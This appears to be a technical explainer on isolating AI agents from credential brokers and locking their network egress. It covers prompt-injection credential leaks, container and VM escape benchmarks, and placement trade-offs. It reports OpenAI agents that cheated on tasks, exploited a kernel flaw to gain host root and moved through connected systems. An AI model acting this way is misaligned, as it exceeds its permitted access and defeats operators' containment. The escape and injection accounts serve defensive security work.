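# Separating AI agents from their credential brokers and making the broker the only network exit

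## What the broker does and what the network lock adds

A credential broker is a proxy, a server that passes on other programs' network requests. It holds the keys and passwords an AI agent needs and adds them to the agent's approved requests on their way out. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. The agent can execute code and make network requests. The physical or virtual machine that runs its code is the agent host. The broker is paired with an egress lock, a set of rules that drops all network traffic leaving the agent host (its egress) except traffic to the broker.

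A coding agent that fixes a bug and opens a pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) needs two credentials. A key from the model's provider, such as Anthropic, authorises every call to the model, and a GitHub token lets the agent read the code and submit the change. Infisical, which sells software for storing secrets, including a broker, uses this pair as its example in *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*. The simple way to supply both credentials is to put them in a file on the agent host or in environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. Each service accepts its credential from anyone who presents it. The problem, according to Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) in *CapSeal*, is that an agent that can use such a credential can also reveal it.

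### How credentials get out

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. A user can type it directly, or an attacker can leave it in a web page or a bug report that the agent will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the flaw may never have a complete fix. A language model does not distinguish internally between instructions and data; it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C recommends relying on safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement.

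Attack success rates have fallen, but not to zero. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants could read the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually cannot. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a later test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, but a stranger who can file bug reports for free can make more than 15 attempts.

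The coding agent's two credentials have already leaked together. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes work by the security researcher Aonan Guan with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Guan opened a pull request with a malicious title on a project that used Anthropic's automated security reviewer. The reviewer posted its Anthropic key and GitHub token in a comment on that pull request. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

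Leaks also happen with no attacker in the conversation. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and code that extend an agent. It found credential leaks in 520 of them, 83 malicious and 437 careless. Most of the careless leaks came from debugging output. A developer prints a key to check that it loaded, and the agent software feeds the printed output back to the model. The key is then in the model's working text, where a question can draw it out.

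Narrower or shorter-lived tokens limit the damage, but Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) points out that expiry and rotation are a burden to manage, and that many services do not support the identity-based tokens that would ease it. Anthropic had a different objection when it redesigned its hosted agent service. The first design ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the obvious fix, restricting the tokens, assumes there are things the model cannot do with a limited token, and that this assumption becomes less safe as models become more capable. Anthropic instead moved the tokens to where the model-written code could not reach them.

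### One request through the broker

Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, says that an agent needs the effect of a credential but doesn't need to possess it. In the version of brokering that Infisical describes, the agent host holds a placeholder such as `__github_token__`, a string that names the credential but doesn't contain it. Docker's *Credentials* explains, for its own sandboxes, that a placeholder is needed because many tools expect the credential variable to have a value. When the coding agent opens its pull request, the following happens.

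1. The agent runs a GitHub tool. The tool reads the placeholder from its environment and writes it into the authorisation header of a request to api.github.com.
2. A proxy setting on the agent host sends the request to the broker's private address instead of to GitHub.
3. The broker identifies the agent. In the agent proxy that Infisical's *Security & Architecture* documents, each request carries a short-lived identity token, and the proxy rejects any request that lacks a valid one. A thief who took this token could not fetch a secret with it, only send traffic to services the agent could already reach.
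4. The broker matches the destination against its rules, finds that this agent may use the GitHub token at this address, and decrypts the real token into its own memory.
5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated call.
6. GitHub's reply travels back through the broker to the agent.

The model key takes the same path, under a rule for the provider's address, at every turn of the loop.

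Much of the protection comes from the match in step 4. The broker puts the real token only into requests bound for GitHub, so an injected agent that posts its entire environment to an attacker's server reveals only the string `__github_token__`. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, using the broker made by their company, Corvic AI. A call to GitHub succeeded although the sandbox held no credential in its environment variables or in 12 usual file locations. Three echo services, which return whatever they receive, showed no credential either. All 16 probes gave the expected result. This was a functional check by the product's own maker, and it did not cover redirects, for instance, or an approved destination controlled by an attacker.

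Kenney and colleagues call brokering "necessary rather than sufficient". For example, if a prompt injection causes the coding agent to delete a branch, the request is valid, the destination is right, and the broker adds a working token. The attacker can't steal the token but can still misuse it through the broker, within whatever the token and the broker's rules permit.

In their test, a call to an economic data service also failed because the connector holding the key added it as a header, while the service expected it in the web address. Brokers that add headers themselves must be configured correctly for each service. With a placeholder, the agent's own tool puts the string where the service expects it, and the broker only swaps the text. But OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, swaps placeholders in headers and web addresses and not in cookies or the request body,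 according to NVIDIA's *Providers*. If it finds a placeholder it cannot resolve, it refuses the request.

### Why the broker has to open encrypted traffic

The agent's tools connect to GitHub and the model provider over HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between the program that sends a request and the server that answers it. A proxy in between can read the hostname at the start of the connection, which is enough to allow or refuse it. But the header containing the placeholder is encrypted, so a proxy that only relays the connection cannot read or replace it. In OpenShell, if the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, it forwards the placeholder unchanged and the service receives a useless string.

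So the broker uses certificates to split the connection in two. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a hostname to a cryptographic key. Before a program sends anything to GitHub, it checks that the signature on GitHub's certificate traces back to a certificate authority on a list kept on its own machine. The operator gives the broker its own certificate authority and adds that authority to the list on the agent host. When the agent's tool connects to api.github.com, the broker creates a certificate for that name, signed under its own authority, and the tool accepts it. The tool's encrypted connection ends at the broker, which decrypts the request and replaces the placeholder with the real credential. The broker then opens a second encrypted connection to GitHub, checking GitHub's certificate in the normal way.

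This is the same technique as a man-in-the-middle attack, except that the machine's owner set it up. Infisical's *Credential Brokering 101* compares it to mitmproxy, a tool developers use to inspect their own traffic. Trusting the broker's certificate doesn't give the agent access to any secrets. But someone who stole the certificate authority's private key and could intercept the agent's traffic could pose as any website. Cloudflare therefore creates a separate, temporary authority for each sandbox. Infisical keeps its root key on its central server and lets each proxy sign with an intermediate certificate that lasts seven days.

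A broker that decrypts every connection also reads traffic that needs no credential. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) explains that the firewall of Vercel, a cloud hosting company, decrypts only connections to domains whose rules require it and passes other permitted connections through unread. A smaller problem is that tools on the agent host look for trusted certificate authorities in different places, so Infisical's launcher sets six environment variables to help common tools find the broker's authority.

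### Who adopted brokering in 2026

Vercel began adding credentials to requests at the edge of its sandboxes in February. Cloudflare announced the same ability on 13 April in *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), and LangChain described its version in May. Anthropic's hosted agents first used a vault and a proxy for tool calls. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a later release that put placeholders in the sandbox and attached the real key at the network boundary to requests for approved domains. NVIDIA also built placeholders into OpenShell, and Infisical publishes an open-source broker named Agent Vault.

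Infisical sees this convergence as a sign that the design is right. It at least suggests that the design is practical, since these companies run it for customers. But they all have a product to promote. Infisical concedes that it is probably biased about how to build a broker, and its advice to put the broker on a separate machine also comes from a vendor.

### What lies between the agent and the broker

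The reasoning behind that advice starts with the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, devices and network for every program on the machine. A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from others on the same machine, though they all share that kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines on a physical host and keeps them apart. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine.

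*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI in healthcare, puts the broker in a separate container from the agent. This improves on the setup its audit found, where credentials were scattered through configuration files that the agent could read. But both containers share a kernel, and code that takes control of it can read the memory of any process on the machine, including the broker's, which holds the decrypted tokens. A broker on the agent's own machine is therefore compromised if that machine's kernel is, which is the first of two claims on which the case for separation rests. Infisical says that a single kernel exploit voids the whole threat model, but doesn't estimate how likely an agent is to manage one.

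Cloudflare's proxy and Vercel's firewall each run on the same physical computer as the agent's sandbox, but for this claim they count as being outside "the agent's own machine" because the agent runs in a virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent that took over that kernel would still have the hypervisor between it and the credentials.

### What the lock adds

The second claim is that a broker the agent can bypass protects only the credentials the broker holds. Step 2 of the brokered request relied on a proxy setting, which programs follow only by convention. Loganathan warns that some programs ignore it, and an agent may run code that nobody has reviewed. If such a program contacts GitHub directly, it presents a placeholder, so GitHub rejects the request and the token stays safe. But the same program can just as easily send the company's private source code to any server on the internet.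 Tuttle stresses that it need not break out of its virtual machine to do this, because an open network connection is enough.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) lists three ingredients of data theft by injection: a confidential value within the agent's reach, untrusted text for it to read, and tools that act on the outside world. The coding agent has all three. A broker removes credentials from the confidential values the agent can reach. A network lock limits what the tools can do by leaving the broker as the only exit, where it can apply an allowlist that permits certain destinations or operations and denies all others. The untrusted text remains, because the agent still has to read bug reports from strangers.

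Without a broker, a network lock can still let credentials out through the destinations it permits. Guan's team also attacked GitHub's Copilot agent, which ran behind a network firewall and two other protections. Four credentials still got out in an ordinary upload to GitHub, which the firewall had to allow so the agent could do its job.

Products often treat the broker and the network lock as separate settings, and the lock may be off by default. Vercel's credential injection also works with open internet access. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* found that Anthropic's vault was sound and its network controls were effective when tested, but that outbound access was unrestricted by default. Infisical's agent proxy by default forwards requests for hosts that no rule mentions, so an agent locked to that proxy could still reach any website the proxy can reach.

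In one configuration, leaving out the network lock also puts the credentials at risk. According to Anthropic's interface documentation, a customer can mark a stored credential as unrestricted, and the service then replaces the placeholder with the real value on any host that the network policy allows. If outbound access is open, a placeholder sent to an attacker's server would arrive as the working key. The second claim therefore assumes a broker that ties each credential to its destination.

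## How likely an agent is to break out of its container or virtual machine

Moving the broker to another machine is worthwhile only if an agent could plausibly take over the kernel of the machine it runs on. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show how often agents escape in everyday use. It comes mainly from a benchmark, an incident at OpenAI and an experiment by a security firm. Agents escaped in all three, but under conditions that differed considerably from an ordinary coding job.

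### Why one kernel flaw opens every container

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call. The kernel checks whether the request is allowed and, if it is, carries it out. The processor enforces this by running ordinary programs in a restricted mode and the kernel in a privileged mode, in which the kernel can read and write all of the machine's memory.

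A container changes how the kernel handles these requests. If a process in the agent's container requests a list of running processes, the kernel leaves out those in other containers. If it requests a file, the kernel looks only in the container's own file system. The container is therefore isolated only by the records of the shared kernel. If a kernel flaw lets a caller write to kernel memory, the agent can change the records that confine it or directly take the tokens of a broker in another container on that kernel, even if the broker's own software has no flaws.

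Operators can reduce the risk of escape with a filter that blocks the system calls a container doesn't need, but a coding agent that compiles and tests software needs many of them. *Dirty Frag* describes a May 2026 test in which a sandbox vendor ran one exploit for a new kernel flaw, also called Dirty Frag, in a container and a microVM. The container had a filter switched on, but it permitted every call the exploit needed. The attacker gained root (full administrative rights) and could read the host's password file. The microVM had no filter and more privileges, yet the exploit compromised only the microVM's own kernel, and every attempt to reach the host from there failed. The vendor has a product to sell, but Ubuntu has also warned about the risk to containers. According to LinuxBot's repost of *Ubuntu Security Update USN-8499-1*, an attacker could use Dirty Frag, or an earlier flaw named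 Copy Fail, to gain root or possibly escape a container.

### What a virtual machine still shares with its host

An agent that has taken over the kernel of its virtual machine (the guest) must also exploit a flaw in something the host provides to escape. The host has to give the guest memory, processor time, a disk and usually a network card, and often a screen and shared folders.

On Linux hosts, several pieces of software run the virtual machine. KVM, part of the host's kernel, runs the guest's code on the real processor and manages its memory. QEMU, an ordinary program, emulates the devices, and a library may carry the guest's network traffic. All of them process data that the guest controls. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* points out that even running the virtual machine with a display adds code that an attacker can exploit.

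A virtual machine therefore exposes much less of the host's kernel than a container does, but it still exposes some. On 6 July 2026 a researcher disclosed Januscape, a KVM flaw that lets a guest crash its host or break out to it. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026), from a maker of cloud software, says that the flaw had been in the kernel since 2010 and affects both Intel and AMD processors. The flaw lies in nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own, and Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* says that an attack requires this feature. In June the same researcher had shown a different KVM escape on Arm processors, which The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* describes as the first public one on that architecture.

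Shared folders are a weak point too. *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026), published by the security vendor Secure.com, describes an agent that ran in a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. The researchers shared one folder with it and typed one prompt. The agent could then use a kernel bug and four design gaps to read and write files across the Mac, including login keys and cloud credentials.

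### The benchmark of March 2026

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built to measure how well models escape from containers. Each of its 18 tasks puts an agent in a container inside a virtual machine, which is meant to hold the agent if it escapes. The agent succeeds if it reads a secret string from a file in the virtual machine but outside the container.

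The researchers planted a known weakness in every task. It is in the orchestration layer (the software that manages groups of containers) in four tasks, in the runtime that starts and configures containers in eight, and in the kernel layer in six. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. The researchers told the agent in the prompt that it was in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness it would find. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

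The large models did well on levels 1 and 2, which consist mostly of configuration mistakes, such as a container that can send commands to the program managing all containers. Marchand and colleagues recall that OpenAI's o1 model had already found this kind of exposed control interface outside the benchmark, during a hacking test in 2024, and used it to read protected files. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

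Help Net Security's *Breaking out* slightly overstated the models' failure when it reported in March that they had not solved the kernel-level exploits. Four of the six kernel tasks are at levels 2 and 3, where the large models had some success, and the other two are at level 5. During development, Claude Opus 4.5 also escaped from one of the level 5 kernel tasks in a way the task's designers had not intended. They had chosen an old kernel for one flaw, and the model used a different one.

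The results went out of date within weeks. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent's exploit had crashed it. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would cut off the agent and alert the operator.

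The researchers had deliberately planted these weaknesses, all of which were already public, and nobody was monitoring the agents. The scores therefore don't measure the odds of an escape from a well-kept production system, but they do show that a capable model can exploit a known weakness once it finds one. The same model could also find new ones. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on Anthropic's own tests. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* quotes the team as saying that the model combined two to four flaws into a working exploit for the Linux kernel in nearly a dozen cases.

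Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with containers inside it as a further layer.

### The kernel exploit of 19 July 2026

In July, agents at OpenAI escaped from a container that had not been set up as an escape test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had removed some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. The incident also included a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks and had turned to cheating.

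By 19 July agents could run code in a container belonging to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They found that the kernel the container shared with its host had a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They fetched an existing exploit, adapted it to the host and obtained root there, then moved on through the connected systems. Ten days earlier, two agents had separately obtained root on the virtual machine that held their own sandbox.

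This is stronger evidence than the benchmark because the flaw was accidental and nobody had asked the agents to escape. But the tasks were about hacking, and some of them may have been impossible to solve as intended, which pushed the agents to look for other routes. OpenAI later built a test of how often its models attack the infrastructure around them during such tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. A well-behaved model on an ordinary job is therefore much less likely to try to escape. This is less reassuring for an agent that reads text from strangers, because an attacker can use prompt injection to tell it to escape.

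### The virtual machine test of August 2026

The security firm Trail of Bits tested the stronger boundary, a virtual machine, using early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. It told the model to break out of the kind of virtual machine its tester normally used for sandboxing. The machine ran on QEMU and KVM under Debian 12, an older Linux release that still gets security updates. Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first crashed the host before it was complete. The agent first used a recently disclosed flaw, then flaws with public fixes that Debian had not shipped, and finally a combination that included previously unknown flaws.

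Schneier (2026) endorsed the conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, writing "It won't work". But the set-up gave the agent some advantages. Trail of Bits started it on the host and let it log in to the guest virtual machine from there. The tester expected crashes and didn't want them to kill the agent, and judged that reading the final exploit would reveal any cheating. Even without cheating, the agent could see which kernel and libraries the host was running. An agent confined to the guest would have to work that out indirectly. It would also have nobody to restart the host after a failed attempt, which was the main human contribution according to the tester. In a monitored system, a host crash should prompt the operator to investigate.

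The host also had its processor mitigations switched off. These are kernel protections against processor flaws that can sometimes let one program read another's memory. Their absence seems to have made little difference. The agent noticed the setting and tried to exploit it, but found the method too unreliable and escaped through software flaws instead.

Before the last escape, Trail of Bits rebuilt QEMU and the networking library from the latest source code but kept Debian's kernel. The newest kernel already had a fix for one of the flaws the agent combined in that escape. The test therefore doesn't show that the agent could have escaped if everything had been up to date, although the previously unknown flaws make that hard to rule out.

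### How long a fix takes to arrive

Developers can patch the flaws that agents find, and they can use the same models to look for others. Some of the faulty code isn't needed. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Paolo Bonzini, who helps maintain QEMU, replied that one of the flaws was in a feature that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 require, and that he would like to retire it. In the long run, this work may well make virtual machines much harder to escape, but someone running an agent today depends on the fixes installed on the machine that hosts it.

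A fix for the Linux kernel appears first in the kernel's own source code. A distribution such as Debian or Red Hat then has to add it to its own kernel, and the operator has to install the update and usually restart the machine. AhnLab's *Linux Kernel Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53362)* lists the first kernel versions that fix the flaw OpenAI's agents used. Cozystack's Januscape advisory dates those versions to 4 July, so the fix had been public for 15 days when the agents exploited the flaw. On 28 August OSG (2026), a consortium for research computing, was still warning its members that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 was exposed in its default configuration.

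The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* that the agency added this flaw in late August. Knox Systems' *Knox CVE Database* (2026) dates the listing to 27 August and the repair deadline to 30 August. The agents had used the flaw six weeks earlier, so an operator who waited for the listing before making repairs would have acted far too late.

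When the Januscape flaw became public, a fix had been available upstream for two days, but the makers of Talos Linux, a system for running clusters of containers, had not yet released a version that included it. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) explains that operators could only switch off nested virtualisation until that release. The fix also has to go into the host's kernel, so customers who rent virtual machines depend on the cloud company to install it, even if they keep the guest up to date.

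The number of flaws makes it hard to choose what to patch first. Alsawaf (2026), a member of the kernel team at the Linux vendor CIQ, used a series of Claude models to sort all 481 kernel flaws published between 1 and 23 July, about 20 a day, at a cost of about $192. In the resulting report, which Alsawaf posted to a security mailing list on 23 July, none of the flaws generally called for an emergency patch. Januscape and the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used four days earlier were both listed as able to wait, mainly because they were "already fixed upstream". But a fix in the source code doesn't protect a machine that still runs the old kernel, and it can show an attacker where to look. In SandboxEscapeBench, telling Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness a task contained roughly doubled its success on the hard tasks.

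Distributions that favour stability copy security fixes into older versions of their software but leave out most other changes, so they miss some security fixes that nobody labelled as such. Two of the flaws that Trail of Bits' agent used had been fixed upstream as ordinary bugs, so a fully updated Debian 12 still had them. Trail of Bits now considers a rapidly updated distribution a requirement for containing capable agents.

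### How minimal hypervisors fared

A hypervisor with fewer features gives an attacker less to exploit. Firecracker, an open-source hypervisor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs microVMs with only a few simple devices, but it still relies on KVM in the host's kernel. A companion program, the jailer, adds a second barrier around each microVM in case a guest escapes the first, as AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains.

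Trail of Bits ran the same model against Firecracker. The model did not escape, but it froze the whole host through kernel flaws, all of which had fixes upstream. A frozen host stops everything running on it, including a broker. This was only one test of one model, and Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, though it calls Firecracker a substantially harder target.

Firecracker has also had flaws. In January 2026, the advisory that describes the jailer disclosed one that allowed files on the host to be overwritten. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed another, reported by Anthropic, that let someone with root in the guest crash the Firecracker process or possibly run code on the host. Running code required further preconditions, such as a custom guest kernel, and the flaw was in an optional feature that is off by default. It affected no AWS services.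 Firecracker's record is much better than that of the ordinary virtual machine in Trail of Bits' test, but it does not justify treating a microVM as unbreakable.

### Assuming that the agent has root

An operator who runs a weak model on a well-maintained machine may never see an escape. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 18% of its SandboxEscapeBench attempts, mostly on the easy tasks. But operators upgrade their models, and the benchmark's hardest tasks went from unsolved to solved in about two months. Kernel flaws are also appearing faster than most people can install the fixes, and an agent can escape with any one that works on its machine.

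It is sensible to assume that a capable agent can get root on the agent host. If the agent works in a container, the host is the machine underneath, including every other container there. If it works in a virtual machine, the host is the whole guest, where many set-ups already give the agent root. Breaking out of the guest to the physical host is harder, and much harder with a minimal hypervisor, but Januscape and the Trail of Bits test show that it can happen.

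OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code in its research systems, and it designed the new arrangement expecting that any single machine in it may be compromised. An agent with root can read every file and every process's memory on its machine, turn off the monitoring software and rewrite the firewall rules. The coding agent's GitHub token and the rule that limits its network traffic therefore both have to be kept where root on the agent host can't reach them.

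## Choosing how far apart to put the agent and the broker

An attacker who controls the agent can get at the broker's credentials by breaking into the broker through the network port where it accepts the agent's requests, or by taking over something the agent and broker share, such as a user account, a kernel or a physical computer. Moving the broker further away removes these shared parts but does little to protect the port, which has to be open wherever the broker runs.

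A compromise domain is everything an attacker controls after taking over one component. The table below lists seven placements, roughly from weakest to strongest, and shows when the broker is in the attacker's domain in each. It mentions gVisor, a program that handles a container's system calls itself so that few of them reach the host's kernel, and confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host. The last column shows what an attacker gains, besides the broker's credentials, by breaking into the broker through its port.

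| Placement | Attacker has the agent's user account | Attacker controls the agent's kernel | Attacker controls the agent's physical host | What falls with the broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same user account | Broker lost | Broker lost | Broker lost | Everything in that account |
| Separate containers on one host | Broker survives | Broker lost | Broker lost | The broker's container |
| Agent in a gVisor container, broker on the same host | Broker survives | Survives if only gVisor has fallen, lost if the host's kernel has | Broker lost | The broker's container |
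| Agent in a virtual machine, broker on its host | Broker survives | Broker survives | Broker lost | A process on the host, next to the hypervisor |
| Two virtual machines on one physical host | Broker survives | Broker survives | Broker lost | The broker's virtual machine |
| Two physical machines | Broker survives | Broker survives | Broker survives | The broker's machine |
| Two confidential virtual machines on one physical host | Broker survives | Broker survives | Survives, apart from possible leaks through shared hardware | The broker's virtual machine |

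### Sharing an account or a kernel

Programs that run under the same user account can normally open each other's files and often read each other's memory. An agent that can run shell commands under the broker's account can therefore look for the credentials without an exploit. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* demonstrates its broker on the same machine as the agent and concedes that this provides no isolation. This setup still prevents accidental leaks, because the agent's configuration contains only placeholders, but it doesn't stop an agent that searches for the credentials.

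An operating system can isolate two programs on the same machine from each other. For agents on a developer's own computer, Infisical has a command that starts a proxy and runs the agent in a sandbox. The agent can't read the proxy's files or the user's stored passwords, and it can reach the network only through the proxy. The kernel enforces these restrictions, so the isolation is about as strong as a container's.

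Putting the agent and the broker in separate containers protects the broker even if the agent becomes root inside its own container. A kernel exploit can still break that separation, and so can a configuration that lets the agent control the software managing both containers. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a hardened version in which the agent's container has no network connection and no special privileges. Its only way out is a socket, a file-like channel to a proxy on the host. This removes most configuration mistakes, but a kernel exploit remains a risk because the container and the host share a kernel.

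gVisor reduces what the agent can do to that kernel. An agent in a gVisor container first has to exploit gVisor itself, and even then it has only limited access to the real kernel. The price is speed. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about the normal rate, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. A coding agent does a lot of that work when it installs packages or compiles a project.

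A virtual machine isn't obviously safer than gVisor. Anthropic rates both as excellent if the operator sets them up correctly, and Trail of Bits' agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. The table ranks the virtual machine higher because it has a separate kernel, but that ranking is better justified for a minimal hypervisor than for a full-featured one. A minimal hypervisor also adds little overhead. Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

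### A virtual machine with the broker on its host

Cloudflare's proxy and Vercel's firewall use roughly this placement. Its weak point is the host, where an agent that escapes will find the credentials.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source version for Linux. Each job runs in its own Firecracker microVM with no network card. The guest and the host communicate through a virtual socket, a direct channel that the hypervisor provides, and the host serves three ports on it. One port carries commands into the guest, and another carries the agent's web requests out to the broker, a proxy on the host. The third delivers the start-up settings once and then closes. A separate program on the host, the signer, must approve each command and connection, and it keeps a signed record of each.

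Tracekit Box's design treats everything in the guest as hostile, including the helper program it installs there, so Ghosh decided against putting monitoring software in the guest.

The host, by contrast, is fully trusted, which is the main weakness of the current version. That version doesn't yet use Firecracker's jailer, the second barrier around each microVM, and the Firecracker process runs under the same user account as the broker, which holds the keys. If an agent took over that process, it would be in the broker's account, restricted only by a filter on system calls. One escape could therefore move this set-up from the fourth row of the table most of the way to the first.

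All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed on real hardware. One confirmed that the guest had no network interface except its internal one, and another that a secret reached the service it belonged to while the guest had only a placeholder. But the checks were scripted, and Ghosh hasn't yet put a capable agent in the guest and told it to escape, or measured how much the design slows an agent down.

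A guest can sometimes read the host's memory without escaping. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next, and wrong guesses leave traces from which another program can work out data it has no right to see. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, an attack of this kind by a guest on the program that runs it. *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025), a summary for a security mailing list, reports that a malicious guest under KVM could read secrets such as encryption keys from QEMU. The underlying weakness affects every generation of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5, and several generations of Intel's.

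The attack reads 32 bytes per second on a Zen 4 processor, according to the paper's abstract, which Semiconductor Engineering reprinted. At that rate, an attacker who had found a 40-character token in memory would need just over a second to read it. The Linux kernel now clears the processor's stored guesses after running a guest and before QEMU resumes, which slows common workloads only slightly. Kaspersky considers a real attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because AMD's memory encryption gives some protection.

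A broker on the host is safer from the VMScape leak if it runs as its own process than if it is built into the program that runs the virtual machine, such as QEMU. According to the kernel documentation that Solar Designer quotes, older protections already covered ordinary programs because the kernel applies them whenever the processor switches from one program to another. QEMU was exposed because it can run straight after the guest, without such a switch.

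### Two virtual machines, and why they may share a computer

Giving the broker its own virtual machine has two advantages over running it directly on the host. An attacker who breaks into the broker through its port controls only that virtual machine, not a process on the host alongside the hypervisor. An agent that escapes only as far as its own hypervisor process needs another exploit to read the broker's memory. But whoever controls the physical host can still read the memory of both virtual machines.

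Operators may be running the agent and the broker on the same physical computer without knowing it. Infisical advises running them on separate machines and calls this a hard boundary. Infisical's *Run a Coding Agent on a VPS Without Exposing Your API Keys* uses two small servers from the cloud company Hetzner, which together cost 10 to 15 euros a month. Small cloud servers are usually virtual machines. The provider divides each physical computer among many customers and decides where each virtual machine runs, so both of a customer's servers can end up on the same computer.

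Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rain* that data can leak between such neighbours on a real cloud. They rented virtual machines from Google and Amazon through ordinary customer accounts. On Google's cloud, they used one machine to read a web server's private key, the same kind of secret a broker holds in memory, from another machine on the same computer. This took 15 hours on average and required no inside knowledge of Google's systems. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack.

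The attack had limits. It worked on older Intel processors and relied partly on a flaw from 2018 that both companies had already deployed defences against. On Amazon's cloud, the researchers obtained only harmless data from the host, because Amazon's hypervisor blocks its own access to guests' memory. Both companies have since installed a fix. A permanent agent host would give an attacker enough time for a 15-hour attack, but one that exists for only a few minutes would not.

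A dedicated host, a physical server that the provider reserves for one customer, keeps other customers' virtual machines away from the broker but adds no protection against the customer's own agent. Hertogh and colleagues carried out their attack on dedicated hosts, to avoid endangering anyone else's data, and both companies confirmed that these run the same hardware and software as shared ones. The only difference is which virtual machines the provider places there. Renting a single dedicated host for both the agent and the broker guarantees that they share a computer. To separate them, the operator needs two dedicated hosts or a provider that offers to spread a customer's machines over different computers.

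If the agent and the broker share a computer, the type of virtual machine matters. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that most attacks of this kind have relied on two virtual machines sharing a processor core. Amazon gives each virtual machine its own cores for its whole lifetime, except for "burstable" types, which are cheap machines meant for light use. A burstable machine is a poor choice for the broker if the agent might run on the same computer, even though the broker has little work to do. Virtual machines on separate cores may still share the processor's largest cache.

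Providers are also working on the hypervisor. AWS (2026) has launched an isolation engine and says it has mathematically proved that the engine keeps virtual machines apart. This should make escapes through software flaws less likely. The proof gives less reassurance about leaks like the one on Google's cloud, which began with a flaw in the processor.

Running the agent and the broker on separate physical machines protects the broker if the agent escapes to its host, and from leaks through a shared processor. The broker also keeps running if the agent crashes its own host, as happened in the Firecracker test. The broker is still exposed through the network port and through any software or administration the two machines have in common.

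### What separation is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the remaining network port matters. Suppose that over some period an agent has a 30% chance of breaking the kernel it runs on and a 5% chance of breaking into the broker over the network. These numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the broker shares that kernel, it is safe only if both attacks fail:

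chance of losing the broker = 1 − (0.70 × 0.95) = 33.5%

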